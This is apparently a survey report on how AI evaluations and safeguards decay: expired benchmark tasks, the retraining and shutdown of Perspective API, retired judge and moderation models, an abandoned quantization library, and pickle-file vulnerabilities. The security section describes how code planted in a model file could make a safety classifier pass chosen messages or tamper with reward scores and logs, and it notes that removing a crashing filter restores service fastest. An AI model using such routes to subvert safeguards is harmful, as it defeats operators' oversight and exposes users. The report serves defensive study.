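Akkil and colleagues tested OpenAI's Operator agent on their revised version of WebVoyager and got a success rate of 68.6%, whereas OpenAI had reported 87% on the original. Expired tasks are not the only possible cause of the gap. The new version also leaves out many easy questions and requires the agent to complete each task on a named website, and the tests took place at different times. So the comparison shows that a revised benchmark can give a very different result, but not which revision was responsible.

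Other researchers have found plenty of outdated tasks too:

- *WebFovea* (2026) reports that in 13 of 100 public tasks on live sites, the reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition. Another 16 sites were unreachable from the researchers' network.
- *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 12% of a sample of tasks from the Mind2Web benchmark expired within a year.
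- anivenu (2026), in *GAIA-Verified*, judged 27 of 165 GAIA questions defective, mostly because web sources had changed or the wording didn't lead to the expected answer. This is one person's audit, though the evidence for each verdict is public.

The GAIA audit used the repaired Parquet version. Converting the files to Parquet had made the benchmark load again, but it couldn't restore deleted web pages or update outdated answers.

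Some newer benchmarks have maintenance plans. *PersonaTrail* (2026) replays recorded visits to each website and keeps a task if at least three replays reach the expected page. Otherwise, a language model is given the correct target and tries to complete the task, to check that it is still possible. The team repairs tasks that fail both checks, or excludes them if repair isn't feasible. The benchmark in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) relies on periodic manual checks, and its developers promise to archive each old version.

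### What the repairs did to Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench gives an agent tasks to complete by typing commands inside a container. People and language models had reviewed the tasks before version 2.0 came out, but within months its issue trackers had more than 50 open defect reports.

Buchanan and colleagues sorted the defects in the 28 tasks they repaired, some of which had more than one. In 12 tasks, a software package, online service or web page had changed since the release. Sixteen had instructions that didn't match the test at the end, and eight had too little memory, time or other resources. Terminal-Bench runs its tasks in containers, but a task can still break if it fetches something from outside its container.

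For the outdated tasks, the team removed the outside dependency where possible and otherwise pinned its version. It then ran a known correct solution to check that the task worked. Asking AI models to spot outdated tasks was less reliable, since cheaper models often disagreed about which ones had changed.

The researchers then ran 19 agents on the old and repaired versions. The general trend was

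new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score,

so an agent with 60% on the old version would get about 64.5% on the new one. Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 did more than 7 points better than the trend and moved up three places. The two weakest agents lost accuracy, perhaps because most of the repaired tasks were hard and those agents rarely solved them either way. The overall ranking changed little.

The largest of these gains came from tasks whose instructions and tests had disagreed from the beginning, so the gains as a whole don't measure the effect of software decay. Buchanan and colleagues don't give a separate figure for the 12 outdated tasks.

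Some of the repairs changed what the benchmark measures. One task asked agents to speed up a database query, but its test also required the database file to stay unchanged, which the instructions never mentioned. The repair added this rule to the instructions. Agents no longer have to guess it, so the task is fairer and probably easier.

Time limits also affect results. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave agents more time, which closed a 20-point gap between two ways of running GPT-5.4. Scores under the original limit had partly measured speed. A maintainer who raises a limit to fix a failing task may also reduce the advantage of faster agents.

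Some proposed repairs only loosened the check at the end of a task until more answers passed, which can let wrong answers through. The team tried to fix the underlying fault instead. When a repair changed a task's difficulty, the team recorded the change and did not try to restore the old pass rate.

Evaluators can also delete faulty tasks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to look for serious defects in a range of benchmarks and found them in more than a quarter of the tasks. Removing those tasks raised average performance by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark.

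Part of such a rise comes from dividing by fewer tasks. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and 10 of the others are impossible, deleting those 10 raises its score from 60% to 67%, although the agent is no better. The new score is a fairer measure of the agent, but only for the kinds of task that remain.

### Broken tasks in a safety test

None of these repair studies measured safety scores, which a broken task could raise rather than lower. An agent that can't open a website loses points on a test of ability, but on a test that counts harmful actions it does no harm and so looks safer than it is. Repairing the task would then make the agent look worse. An alert set to go off when a safety score falls would not go off when the task broke, but might well go off after the repair.

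Some safety tests avoid live websites, so a redesign of a public website can't affect their results. *WebForge* describes ST-WebAgentBench, which adds safety rules to the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark that runs its own self-contained websites. Agents completed 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% while also following the rules.

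## What happens when a hosted classifier is changed or shut down, or a library is abandoned?

When a company changes a hosted classifier, often without announcing it, the same text can get a different score the next day. Once the company closes the service, nobody can use it to score new text. For example, Google's subsidiary Jigsaw retrained its free classifier, Perspective API, without always telling users, and will close it on 31 December 2026.

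An abandoned library causes a slower problem. Users keep their copies, but nobody adapts the code when the software around it changes.

### What Perspective measured

Jigsaw built Perspective with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team and launched it in 2017, mainly to help publishers moderate comments. A program sends it a short text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Perspective gives separate scores for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, threats and attacks on someone's identity. It is a safety classifier, so the studies described here directly concern a safeguard.

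Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* why the Perspective API became so popular. It was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. The *New York Times* and other publishers built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. It also beat academic classifiers at finding hate speech in real tweets, though all of them did badly.

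Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation, so a threat at the end of a long answer would not have affected the score. Early versions rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, a fault that Jigsaw itself published. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective rated German text as much more toxic than text in other languages. A moderator relying on it would have acted against about four times as many tweets in German as in English translations of the same tweets.

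### One tool for labelling, filtering and grading

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. In 83 of them, researchers compared it with other classifiers or tested it on a benchmark. Another 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure the tone of online discussions, and 29 to filter training data. The remaining 18 were critiques. The split is approximate because one author sorted the papers by hand, mostly from extracts. As a check, an AI model also labeled the type of use, and its labels matched the author's for 80% of the papers.

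Researchers also used Perspective's scores as labels for training other classifiers. The same tool could therefore label the training data, filter it and score the finished model. Several studies have found that Perspective tends to wrongly rate harmless sentences in African-American English as toxic. A developer who filtered a training set with it would remove many of those sentences, and the resulting model would seldom write in that dialect. Perspective would then rate the model as less toxic, but part of the apparent improvement would come from the loss of the dialect.

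Hartmann and colleagues describe other problems. Some researchers used the toxicity score to measure things it was not designed for, such as political incivility. On tweets by members of the US Congress, no threshold gave an F1 score above 0.33 against human labels. (F1 combines false alarms and missed cases into one number, where 1 is perfect.) Outsiders could measure Perspective's biases but couldn't trace the causes, because Jigsaw had not documented who labelled the training data.

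The survey shows how widely researchers relied on Perspective, but not how many of their conclusions were wrong, because Hartmann and colleagues did not redo the studies.

### Scoring the same texts again

Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, because slurs and coded insults change. But it gave users no way to request an earlier version. It announced some updates in an online group and warned there that it could not announce them all.

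*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) measures how much Perspective's scores changed. It uses RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into an opening and a continuation. In a test, a language model continues the openings and Perspective scores what it writes. The collection's creators had scored the original sentences before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same text again in February 2023.

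The number of openings with a score above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The researchers call this a 49% reduction, although their counts work out to 46%. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way. The creators had also chosen the full sentences so that a quarter scored above 0.75, but by 2023 only 5% did.

Many of the changes look like improvements, so the newer version was probably the better classifier. Some of the openings whose scores fell the most contained foreign names or technical words such as "IoT" and "Bitcoin", while those whose scores rose the most seem to have contained slurs. But the new scores could no longer be compared with the old ones.

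This affected HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford University that ranked 37 language models on toxicity and many other measures. HELM's maintainers added models over time and kept each model's scores from the day it was tested. The main toxicity measure was the toxic fraction, the share of a model's continuations that score above 0.5. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved continuations of all 37 models with the version of Perspective running at the time. The table shows four models, with the least toxic ranked first.

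| Model | Toxic fraction in HELM | Rescored | Rank in HELM | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 10.7% | 9.0% | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 10.4% | 9.5% | 32 | 27 |
| Microsoft TNLG v2 7B | 9.6% | 9.6% | 30 | 32 |
| Anthropic's model | 9.3% | 9.5% | 26 | 31 |

The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, but 24 changed rank, because a model can fall when others overtake it. Microsoft's model dropped two places with the same score. Many models near text-curie-001 were less than two percentage points apart, so a fairly small correction moved it up twelve places. The top of the table hardly changed, and models from Cohere, where the researchers worked, held most of the top places in both rankings.

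These models are long out of date, so their ranking is only of historical interest. But HELM was about six months old at the time, which shows how soon mixing old and new scores can distort a comparison.

Mixed scores can also flatter a new method. In 2022, the developers of UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic, tested it with Perspective and took the scores of rival techniques from an older paper. One of their measures was expected maximum toxicity. For each opening, the model writes 25 continuations, and the measure takes the highest of their scores, then averages over all N openings:

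EMT = (1/N) Σ max(s₁, …, s₂₅)

UDDIA's published result was 33.2%. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations with Jigsaw's Perspective a few months later, the result was 23.6%, and they found no announcement from Jigsaw that explained the drop. After they rescored the rival techniques too, UDDIA did worse relative to them than in the published comparison. Newer versions of Perspective generally gave lower scores, which favored techniques tested later.

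### The closure, and what saved scores preserve

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says Jigsaw is closing Perspective because advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool of this kind, and because it is turning to other problems. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher limits after February 2026. It offers no direct help with migration, but mentions other tools inspired by Perspective.

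Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets and benchmarks through Perspective and published the results. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026, they obtained scores for 5.9 million of 6.2 million texts. Most of the failures were in languages Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. They couldn't see Perspective's version number, so they recorded the time of each request instead.

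Researchers can use these scores to check an old claim about one of the datasets, or to see how a new classifier differs from Perspective on the same text. They can't use them to score text that isn't in the archive. For example, the archive includes the sentences in RealToxicityPrompts, but running that test on a new language model produces new continuations. These have no saved scores, so from January 2027 nobody can run the test as designed.

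A developer could train a new classifier to reproduce Perspective's saved scores. It would copy Perspective's biases and add new errors, especially on text unlike the archived datasets. Hartmann and colleagues say the archive should be used only for historical comparison, and recommend human labels or an open classifier for new evaluations.

The archive also leaves out the texts, partly to respect the datasets' licences. It contains only record identifiers and scores, so users have to download the original datasets, and some of the social media posts may no longer be available. The scores come only from the version that was running in summer 2026. The only remaining scores from earlier versions are those that researchers published.

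Some researchers were still using Perspective in its last year. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, used it to grade GPT-2's answers with and without a detoxifying technique, and saved every raw reply from the service. Readers can use those replies to check the study's averages after the shutdown, but they will need a different classifier to grade new answers.

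### What a replacement would need

Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a successor. The most relevant to software decay are these:

- Each release has a version that researchers can cite and use again later.
- The documentation states what the tool measures and where it stops being valid.
- The weights, training data and labelling instructions are open to outside inspection.
- No single company controls the tool, and nobody uses it to grade models trained on its own labels.
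- Several institutions pay for it, so that one of them can leave without ending the service.

The other five concern conversational context, disagreement between labellers, results for each language, the involvement of affected communities, and independent audits.

Hartmann and colleagues find that no current classifier meets even the first two requirements together. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Guard models such as Llama Guard are more flexible because they take their definition of harm from the prompt, but users rarely keep careful track of prompt versions. In this position paper, Hartmann and colleagues did not test any of the replacements or estimate what a new one would cost.

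A company can also hand over a tool instead of closing it. Meta transferred Dynabench, a platform for building benchmarks, to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release at least Perspective's model versions and labelling instructions, which would let others run or inspect it after the closure.

### OpenAI's moderation service

OpenAI's moderation service is an obvious alternative to Perspective, since it is also free and checks for hate, harassment, violence and other harms. OpenAI plans to upgrade the model continuously, and warns customers that any policy based on its scores "may need recalibration over time". Customers therefore know to expect changes, but they can't tell from the warning when one has happened.

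The guide's examples all use the name `omni-moderation-latest`, which always refers to the newest version. Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI for offering only this name. That may be slightly unfair, because OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* also mentions a dated version, `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`.

A dated or numbered version prevents silent changes only until the provider retires it. OpenAI's previous moderation model had a numbered version, `text-moderation-007`, and OpenAI describes such versions as a way to keep a model's behaviour consistent. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 28 April 2025 that it would withdraw that version and the "stable" and "latest" ones. All three stopped working on 27 October 2025.

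OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes a more accurate classifier based on GPT-4o, with extra categories and recalibrated scores. Switching to it could be as simple as changing one name in the code, but a customer who kept an old threshold would have been applying it to scores on a new scale.

Customers leaving Perspective have the same problem. Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, whereas OpenAI says its scores reflect how likely a text is to belong in a category. Suppose that a score of 0.8 really did mean an 80% chance of toxicity in Jigsaw's half-and-half dataset. In a forum where a share r of the messages is toxic, the chance for a message with score s would be

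p = rs / (rs + (1 − r)(1 − s)).

With r = 0.02 and s = 0.8, p is about 0.075. Two classifiers could therefore agree completely about a message and still score it 0.8 and 0.075, because they assume different proportions of toxic text. If an operator switched from the first to the second and kept a threshold of 0.7, the new filter would let the message through. Perspective's scores were not calibrated well enough for the formula to convert them, so the operator has to choose a new threshold by testing the new classifier on messages with known labels.

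### How long judge models last

Providers also retire the hosted models that evaluation harnesses use as judges. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants. It may give as little as two weeks for preview models, and it can shorten any of these periods for safety or legal reasons. Once a model has a shutdown date, customers can find it in an API field.

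The table lists some closures OpenAI has announced since 2025 that affect safeguards or evaluations, or could affect them if someone uses the model as a judge.

| Model or service | Notice | Shutdown | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-moderation | 28 April 2025 | 27 October 2025 | omni-moderation |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version), GPT-4 Turbo | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | gpt-5.6-sol |
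| Evals platform | 3 June 2026 | 30 November 2026 | Promptfoo |
| GPT-5, o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | gpt-6.1-sol |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | gpt-6-luna |

OpenAI gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months' notice of the shutdown. It doesn't explain in its schedule why this was shorter than the six months promised for generally available models. The suggested replacement can also change before a shutdown. In August 2026, OpenAI recommended gpt-5.6-sol to users of GPT-5 and o3, but by mid-November it was recommending gpt-6.1-sol. A team that had already started testing gpt-5.6-sol would have had to decide whether to start again with gpt-6.1-sol.

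Once a judge model is shut down, a benchmark that uses it can't run as published. A newer judge might be better, but if it grades more strictly, a model tested after the change will look worse than an equally good one tested before. OpenAI advises customers to run the same requests on both models and compare the outputs before switching. For a judge, this means having both models grade the same set of answers, which is possible only while the old one is still available. OpenAI sometimes sells continued access to a retired model on dedicated capacity, but it doesn't promise this.

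Some providers may redirect requests instead of rejecting them. According to TrustList's *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash API calls reroute to newer models*, Google began sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 December 2026. This is a secondary report, and Google's own terms may differ in detail. If it is right, a harness that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge could still run this month, but Gemini 3.8 Flash would do the grading. An error message would be more useful to an evaluator who needs to know which judge produced a score.

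### The end of OpenAI's Evals platform

Evals was a hosted OpenAI service where developers could store tests, run them on a model and grade the answers. OpenAI made existing tests read-only on 31 October 2026 and scheduled the shutdown for 30 November, so customers' tests would stop running even if nothing was wrong with them.

OpenAI recommends moving to Promptfoo, a program that keeps tests in a file next to the customer's own code. Promptfoo is organised differently from OpenAI's product, so customers can't copy everything across directly. The migration guide mentions a button for exporting tests in Promptfoo's format, but one user, cboisen, could not find it (*Deprecation notice*). Other users may have had no trouble.

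OpenAI announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo, which it called an AI security platform (OpenAI, 2026). Promptfoo has promised to maintain the open-source version and to support models from many providers. Customers who move to Promptfoo still depend somewhat on OpenAI's plans, but they can keep a copy of the program and their tests, which is an improvement on a hosted dashboard.

### Hosted services compared with self-run models

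Users of a hosted classifier don't need a GPU, and they don't have to repair the classifier when PyTorch or Transformers changes. When the provider fixes a fault, every customer gets the fix at once. Perspective's users got better scores for foreign names and technical words without doing anything, whereas a copy of the 2020 version would have kept flagging them. But faults also reach everyone at once, as Anthropic's did in 2025, and customers may have no version number to help them work out what happened.

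An operator that runs its own model has the weights, and nobody can withdraw them. The operator decides when to update, can rerun last year's messages on last year's version, and can retrain the model if it treats German speakers unfairly. But the operator also has to pay for the hardware and maintain the drivers, libraries and inference engine, and the model won't learn new slurs until someone trains it on them.

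Self-run models can be faulty from the start. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) tested compressed general-purpose models from a public registry on small programming tasks. One heavily compressed 3-billion-weight Qwen model answered with strings of unrelated words, such as "program", "demon" and "Audi". Another copy of the model passed all 15 tests, although its 1.8-gigabyte file was only slightly larger than the 1.7-gigabyte file of a copy that didn't work, so small size alone does not explain the failures. None of these models was a safeguard, but a compressed guard model could be broken in the same way, and a wrapper like Mozilla.ai's would then let every message through.

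Researchers have a strong reason to run their own model, because results from different years have to be comparable. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with clear version numbers for new projects. The choice is less clear for a company that moderates live messages, which may benefit more from regular updates than from a fixed scale, provided someone checks the threshold after each update. A small team without a GPU specialist might also run its own classifier so badly that a hosted one would protect users better, even if it changes. None of the studies compared the two options over several years, so there are no figures for how often each one fails.

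### AutoAWQ after its developer stopped

Operators who run a model locally also depend on the people who maintain its libraries. AutoAWQ was a library for compressing language models with a method called AWQ, which usually stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Operators do this to fit a large model on a cheaper GPU. A single developer maintained AutoAWQ in their free time, even though it had more than 2 million downloads and people had used it for over 7,000 models on Hugging Face.

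The developer eventually stopped maintaining AutoAWQ. The final notice lists the last versions tested together, PyTorch 2.6.0 and Transformers 4.51.3, and the developer asks users to report any later incompatibility to the Transformers project. The first regular Transformers release planned to support Llama Guard 4 was 4.52.0, so an operator who wanted to compress that classifier with AutoAWQ would have been outside the tested range from the beginning.

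AutoAWQ imports a component called `PytorchGELUTanh` from Transformers when it starts. A later version of Transformers no longer had that component, so AutoAWQ crashed, as ThommyB reported in *A bit of frustration with Quantization*. AutoAWQ's own code had not changed. The fix would probably have been small, but AutoAWQ was no longer maintained, so each user had to edit the code, go back to an older version of Transformers or find another tool.

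A crash at least stops the program before it does any harm. If an update instead made an abandoned library produce NaN scores, some filters would let the affected messages through, and nobody would be responsible for fixing the library.

AutoAWQ's users could switch to LLM Compressor, a library in which the vLLM project had taken over the work. A forum user, ThommyB, tried switching and reported missing libraries, naming conflicts and version conflicts. Another user replied with a link to working examples.

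AutoAWQ was open source and did not depend on a large company, yet it still lost its maintainer, so openness and independence don't guarantee that a tool will be maintained. Hartmann and colleagues' requirement for several funders addresses this risk better than their requirement for independence does. Openness still helped, because another project could take over the code. Perspective's users can't do the same unless Jigsaw releases the model.

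Operators who had already compressed a model were better off than those who still needed to, because they only needed an engine that could load the finished file. Compressing the original weights again with the new library may produce slightly different numbers. These differences can change a guard model's error rates, as compression did for Meta's Llama Guard 3.

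## Why can loading an old model file be a security risk?

A model file in pickle format can run code on the computer that loads it. If somebody has put harmful code in the file, that code runs during loading, before the model scores any messages. Older models are more likely to come in this format because PyTorch has used pickle for years.

Library developers have responded with a safer format and stricter loading rules. These reduce the risk, but they can also stop an old safety classifier from loading.

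### How pickle and safetensors files work

A model in memory consists of Python objects, such as arrays of weights and lists of settings. To save the model, a program converts these objects to a sequence of bytes. Another program later rebuilds the objects from the bytes, a step called deserialization.

A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding saved objects, and Python carries them out in order. Most do something simple, such as creating a number or adding it to a list. Others make Python look up a function by name and call it, because Python can rebuild some objects only by running code. The function doesn't have to be related to the model. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file can call almost any function available to Python, and that people have warned about this publicly since 2011.

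Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as an alternative. A safetensors file has a header that lists the name and number format of each array, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and never calls a function named in the file. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned the security company Trail of Bits to audit the library, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*.

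The drawback of this safety is that a safetensors file can't hold a whole model. It contains the weights, but the code for using them has to come from a library or elsewhere.

### What is at stake for a safeguard

Code in a model file runs with the permissions of the program that loaded it. For a safety classifier, that program usually also computes the score, compares it with the threshold and writes the log. An attacker who controls that program can make the filter return "safe" for certain messages and behave normally for all others. They could also change the recorded results on an evaluation server, or the reward model scores that another model learns from, while the operator sees ordinary outputs and no errors.

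Kellas and colleagues report that researchers have found malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, including some that stole login credentials. *BC-Breaking Change*, by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, mentions a ByteDance intern who sabotaged the training of models by hiding code in checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The ByteDance case is more relevant to reward models because the files came from inside the company and the target was the training itself.

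Neither account concerns a safeguard. There seems to be no published case of an attacker taking over a safety classifier or reward model through its model file, so the danger to safeguards is an inference from how they load files.

### How common are pickle files?

Kellas and colleagues counted the file formats in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten dates between January 2023 and March 2025. At the last count, 44.9% of these repositories contained a pickle file.

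In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) later scanned newer models, in popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found 10,125 files with extensions that suggested pickle. They counted 8,859 of these as pickle files because Hugging Face's own scanner had valid results for them. They checked the other 1,266 and found that 685 used pickle, 580 did not, and one was inaccessible. That makes 9,544 pickle-based files, concentrated in 929 repositories, an average of about ten per repository.

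*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened to older models after safetensors came out.

| Study | Repositories | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | 16,661 of any age, at least 1,000 downloads a month, March 2025 | 44.9% contained a pickle file |
| Qin and colleagues | 10,023 less than about a year old, more than 1,000 downloads a month | 9.3% contained a pickle-based file |
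| Casey and colleagues | 1,032 created before September 2022 and edited in 2024 | About 400 had added a converted copy, and 394 of those kept the old file |

The first two rows cover different sets of models, so they don't show a fall from 45% to 9% in a year. The 2025 count includes everything people still downloaded, however old, while the 2026 scan leaves out every model from before July 2025. The scan is a good guide to what developers publish now, but the 2025 figure is more relevant to someone who runs a toxicity classifier from 2021.

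Repositories that offered only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month, and those that offered both pickle and safetensors files had 1.7 billion. But a program that fetches a model from a repository with both may load only the safetensors copy, so the larger number is a poor measure of how often people load pickle files.

Almost all the conversions that Casey and colleagues found were automatic. Hugging Face runs a tool that makes a safetensors copy of a model and sends it to the owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept. Of more than 43,000 such requests, 83.5% were still open and 13.9% had been accepted. The researchers suggest that developers may distrust the tool or the format. Many owners may also never have looked at the requests, since anybody can request a conversion of any public model. The study's sample of 1,032 repositories probably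 overstates how common converted copies are, because it includes only repositories edited in 2024, and abandoned models are less likely to have been converted.

Some safeguards are distributed as pickle files. In September 2025, Hugging Face's *roberta_toxicity_classifier* had only one weights file, a pickle file from almost four years earlier. The site's scanner found three functions and classes in it, all ordinary parts of Python or PyTorch, so nothing suggests that the file is harmful. For Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, which filters generated images, somebody had proposed a safetensors copy in a pull request, but the pickle file was still alongside it.

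### A fix that needed more fixes

PyTorch has had a restricted loading mode since version 1.13, released in 2022. It allows only a short list of functions that ordinary weights need and rejects any file that uses others. At first, users had to turn it on with the `weights_only` setting.

According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-24357* (January 2025), vLLM loaded downloaded checkpoints in the unrestricted mode, so a malicious file could run code on the server. (A CVE number identifies a publicly reported vulnerability.) vLLM's developers fixed this by turning on the restricted mode.

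The repair depended on the restricted mode being safe, as PyTorch's documentation said it was. Then a researcher showed that a malicious file could run code in that mode too, as *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* describes in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. According to *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the flaw affected PyTorch up to version 2.5.1, and version 2.6.0 repaired it. A comment in a Red Hat bug report traces the flaw to PyTorch's continued support for an old file format that it could load only in the unsafe way.

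vLLM's fix was now worthless on older versions of PyTorch, and vLLM's own requirements file asked for version 2.5.1. Anyone who followed the standard installation got a vulnerable combination, according to OSV's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025). The pinned version had kept vLLM's behaviour stable and had also kept the hole open. vLLM 0.8.0 closed it by moving to PyTorch 2.6.0.

Version 2.6.0 did not fix every flaw in the restricted mode. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes another that could corrupt memory and possibly let a file run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed it, but the fix took longer to reach some operating systems. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* listed the PyTorch 2.6.0 package in one of its releases as vulnerable.

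The last PyTorch version tested with AutoAWQ predates the fix in PyTorch 2.10.0. Both of Ai2's containers for RewardBench also predate it. People use RewardBench to load reward models that strangers have published, and the flaw is a problem only if one of those models comes as a pickle file.

Updating does not always improve security. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) describes how PyTorch 2.8.0 turned off one of its integrity checks by default, which left vLLM 0.10.2 and later versions open to crashes, and perhaps worse, from malformed input. That input came from users' requests, not from model files.

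### The flaw in Transformers

A related flaw affected people who train models with the Transformers library's Trainer tool. When Trainer resumes an interrupted training run, it loads the weights and a small file with the state of the random number generator, so that the run continues as if it had not been interrupted. OSV's *CVE-2026-1839* (2026) reports that Trainer loaded this file without turning on the restricted mode, which was unsafe with any version of PyTorch below 2.6. The developers fixed the flaw in a preview of Transformers 5.

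An earlier compatibility fix had changed the same step. When PyTorch made its restricted mode the default, Trainer could no longer resume some runs because their saved state included NumPy objects that weren't on PyTorch's list of permitted objects. Rogozhkin's *Add safe_globals to resume training on PyTorch 2.6* added them to the list during loading. But this code did nothing on older versions of PyTorch, as SemanticDiff points out in *Fix unsafe torch.load() in _load_rng_state allowing arbitrary code execution*. A developer who saw the list in the code could easily have assumed that it restricted loading on every version.

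Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1839* lists severity scores of 6.5, 6.7 and 7.8 out of 10 from three organisations, which disagree about factors such as how difficult an attack would be. A team uses this part of the library when it continues training a reward model from somebody else's checkpoint, but an operator who only runs a finished classifier does not. Converting the weights to safetensors would not have protected the team, because the unsafe file is separate from the weights.

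### When a repair stops an old model from loading

PyTorch (2025) announced the new default on 29 January with version 2.6, describing it as "an important security improvement measure" that breaks backward compatibility. Users had seen warnings about the change since version 2.4.

Whether an old file still loads depends on what its author saved. According to mikaylagawarecki, plain weights should load as before. If the author saved the entire model as a Python object, which PyTorch's developers advise against, loading now fails unless the user turns the restriction off. Files that contain NumPy arrays or certain other objects load only after the user approves each kind of object.

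The error message that a user posted in *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model* includes instructions for turning the restriction off and a warning to do so only if the file is trusted. Someone trying to restore a broken service may apply the one-line fix without first checking where the file came from. Some libraries turn the restriction off for their users. The text-processing library flair does this in its loading code because its models need functions that PyTorch doesn't allow.

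After the 2025 vulnerability, Transformers went further and began requiring PyTorch 2.6 or later to load pickle-based files (Cyrilvallez, *Force torch>=2.6 with torch.load to avoid vulnerability issue*). The rule applies regardless of what a file contains, so if an operator updated Transformers but kept PyTorch 2.5, the toxicity classifier from 2021 would probably stop loading, even though its file contains nothing suspicious. The operator would have to find a safetensors copy or update PyTorch, with the same risk of changed scores that the GPT-2 team met after its own security upgrade.

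A public log from November 2025 shows that an app on Hugging Face crashed at startup because Transformers could not load the pickle file of the Stable Diffusion safety checker. The beginning of the log is missing, so the cause of the failure is uncertain. The new version rule could explain it, but so could a damaged download. The log also shows that the app downloaded a 1.22-gigabyte safetensors file, the same size as the converted copy in the pull request, so the app may have had a loadable version of its filter on disk when it crashed.

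The whole app crashed, so nobody got unfiltered images. But the quickest way to get such an app running again is to delete the line that loads the filter.

Sometimes an operator can't update. In the forum thread *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a user who had to stay on that version tried to copy ten changes from PyTorch 2.6 into it and got a series of errors. The reply was that such an old version probably wasn't worth repairing, and that the vulnerability matters only to people who load untrusted models. That answer is reasonable for a team that loads one classifier from a file it has had for years, but it doesn't help a team that tests other people's reward models.

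Hugging Face's removal of dataset scripts similarly blocked a way to run unwanted code, but it also broke harmless files that used them and stopped GAIA from loading.

### Scanners and restricted loaders

A scanner checks a pickle file for suspicious functions before anybody loads it. A restricted loader opens the file but runs only what is on an approved list. Kellas and colleagues compared two scanners and two restricted loaders, including their own loader, PickleBall, on 252 harmless models and 84 that they had classed as malicious.

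| Tool | Type | Malicious files missed, of 84 | Harmless files rejected, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Scanner | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | Loader | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Loader | 0 | 51 |

Another drawback of ModelTracer is that it loads the file to watch what happens. Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their tests because they considered it unsafe to run on one's own computer.

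False alarms are a bigger problem for scanners than the table suggests, because malicious files are rare. If a share r of all files is malicious, and a scanner flags a share d of those and a share f of the harmless ones, the chance that a flagged file is malicious is

p = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f).

ModelScan's results give d = 0.893 and f = 0.063. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, p is about 0.014, so roughly 70 of every 71 alarms would be false. One in 1,000 is an assumption, but the real scan also suggests that most alarms are false. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face's scanner had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. The site had marked another 2,998 files with "caution", a third of all files with valid results, and people who see so many warnings will probably stop reading them.

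Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, tries to reduce false alarms by examining how a file uses a suspicious function. It follows the file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then uses a language model to judge whether the relevant steps make sense for loading a model. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones on average. The researchers built the test set themselves, partly from cases that other scanners had got wrong, so the comparison with those scanners somewhat favours DITTO. By default, DITTO also depends on a hosted language model, and it takes its list of functions that need no further check from whichever version of PyTorch the user has installed. Its results can therefore change when the language model or PyTorch version changes.

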